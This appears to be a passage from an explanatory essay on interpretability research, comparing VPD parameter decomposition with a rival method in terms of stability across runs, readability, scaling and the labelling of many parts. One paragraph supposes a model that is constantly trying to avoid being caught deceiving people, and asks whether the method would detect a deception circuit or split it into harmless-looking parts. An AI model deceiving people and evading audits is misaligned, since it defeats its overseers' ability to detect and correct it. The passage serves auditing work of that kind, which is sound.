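In toy networks, researchers know the right answer because they designed the task. Bushnaq and colleagues write that looking for a real network's true mechanisms first requires accepting that such mechanisms exist, and they are not sure of that.

One source of evidence is whether the same parts come back when the decomposition is run again from a different random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The average similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. For whole parts it was only 0.28, because a rank-one part's similarity is the product of its two directions' similarities. Untrained parts scored about 0.01, so the runs find something in common, but most parts don't come back in recognisable form.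 Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.61 to 0.81, although those trained on the final output did no better than VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a range of decompositions may be equally good. This would fit the finding that even a tiny XOR network can be explained in thousands of ways. An auditor would face the same problem, because two decompositions with different parts might lead to different warnings.

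Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone can't determine which decomposition is right. Their method ties each part to a feature of the network's activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of one weight matrix. To test readability, they showed a language model four texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the model succeeded 62% of the time for their parts and 20% for VPD's, the same as guessing.

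That result is less damaging to VPD than it looks. On their own small model, Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD's parts about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders, at least when they ignored the lowest importance values. They also warn that the method needs extensive tuning for each new model, so a rival team may not have found the best settings. Cao and colleagues dropped the loss terms that make the parts add up to the weights and make them removable in any combination, because they found that these terms had mixed or negative effects. They describe a transcoder as a special case of their method. Their method gains readability and scale but gives up the requirements meant to distinguish a decomposition of the weights from an imitation of them.

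### Ten thousand parts

A four-layer model is tiny by current standards. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In the paper, however, they expect new problems to appear in larger models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also describes the method's scalability as an open question. Cao and colleagues worked with an 8-billion-parameter model but decomposed only one of its matrices.

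A commenter on the forum post worried that the method favours parts that are rarely active, while the circuits most worth finding might be active all the time. If a model were constantly trying not to get caught deceiving people, the circuit for this could be active on a large share of tokens. VPD penalises such parts more, but it doesn't exclude them. The pair that makes attention heads attend to recent tokens is active at more than 96% of positions. It is less clear whether VPD would keep a frequently active deception circuit in one piece or split it into many parts that each seem harmless.

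Even for the small model, 10,000 parts are not yet a summary. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label the most active parts in about eight words each, or about 80,000 words in total, the length of a novel. One label reads "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes", and another mentions a "lack of clear pattern". Somebody who read them all would know roughly when each part is active but not how the parts work together, and 10,000 parts form about 50 million pairs. Interstice had feared that a Go program's knowledge might turn out to be a weighted sum of 20,000 features, and this list is not much easier to hold in mind.

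Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the reading. They also suggest decomposing less, for example by using only one kind of text or by decomposing only the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. With the second approach, an auditor who wanted to know what fine-tuning had added could ignore everything the model had learned before it.
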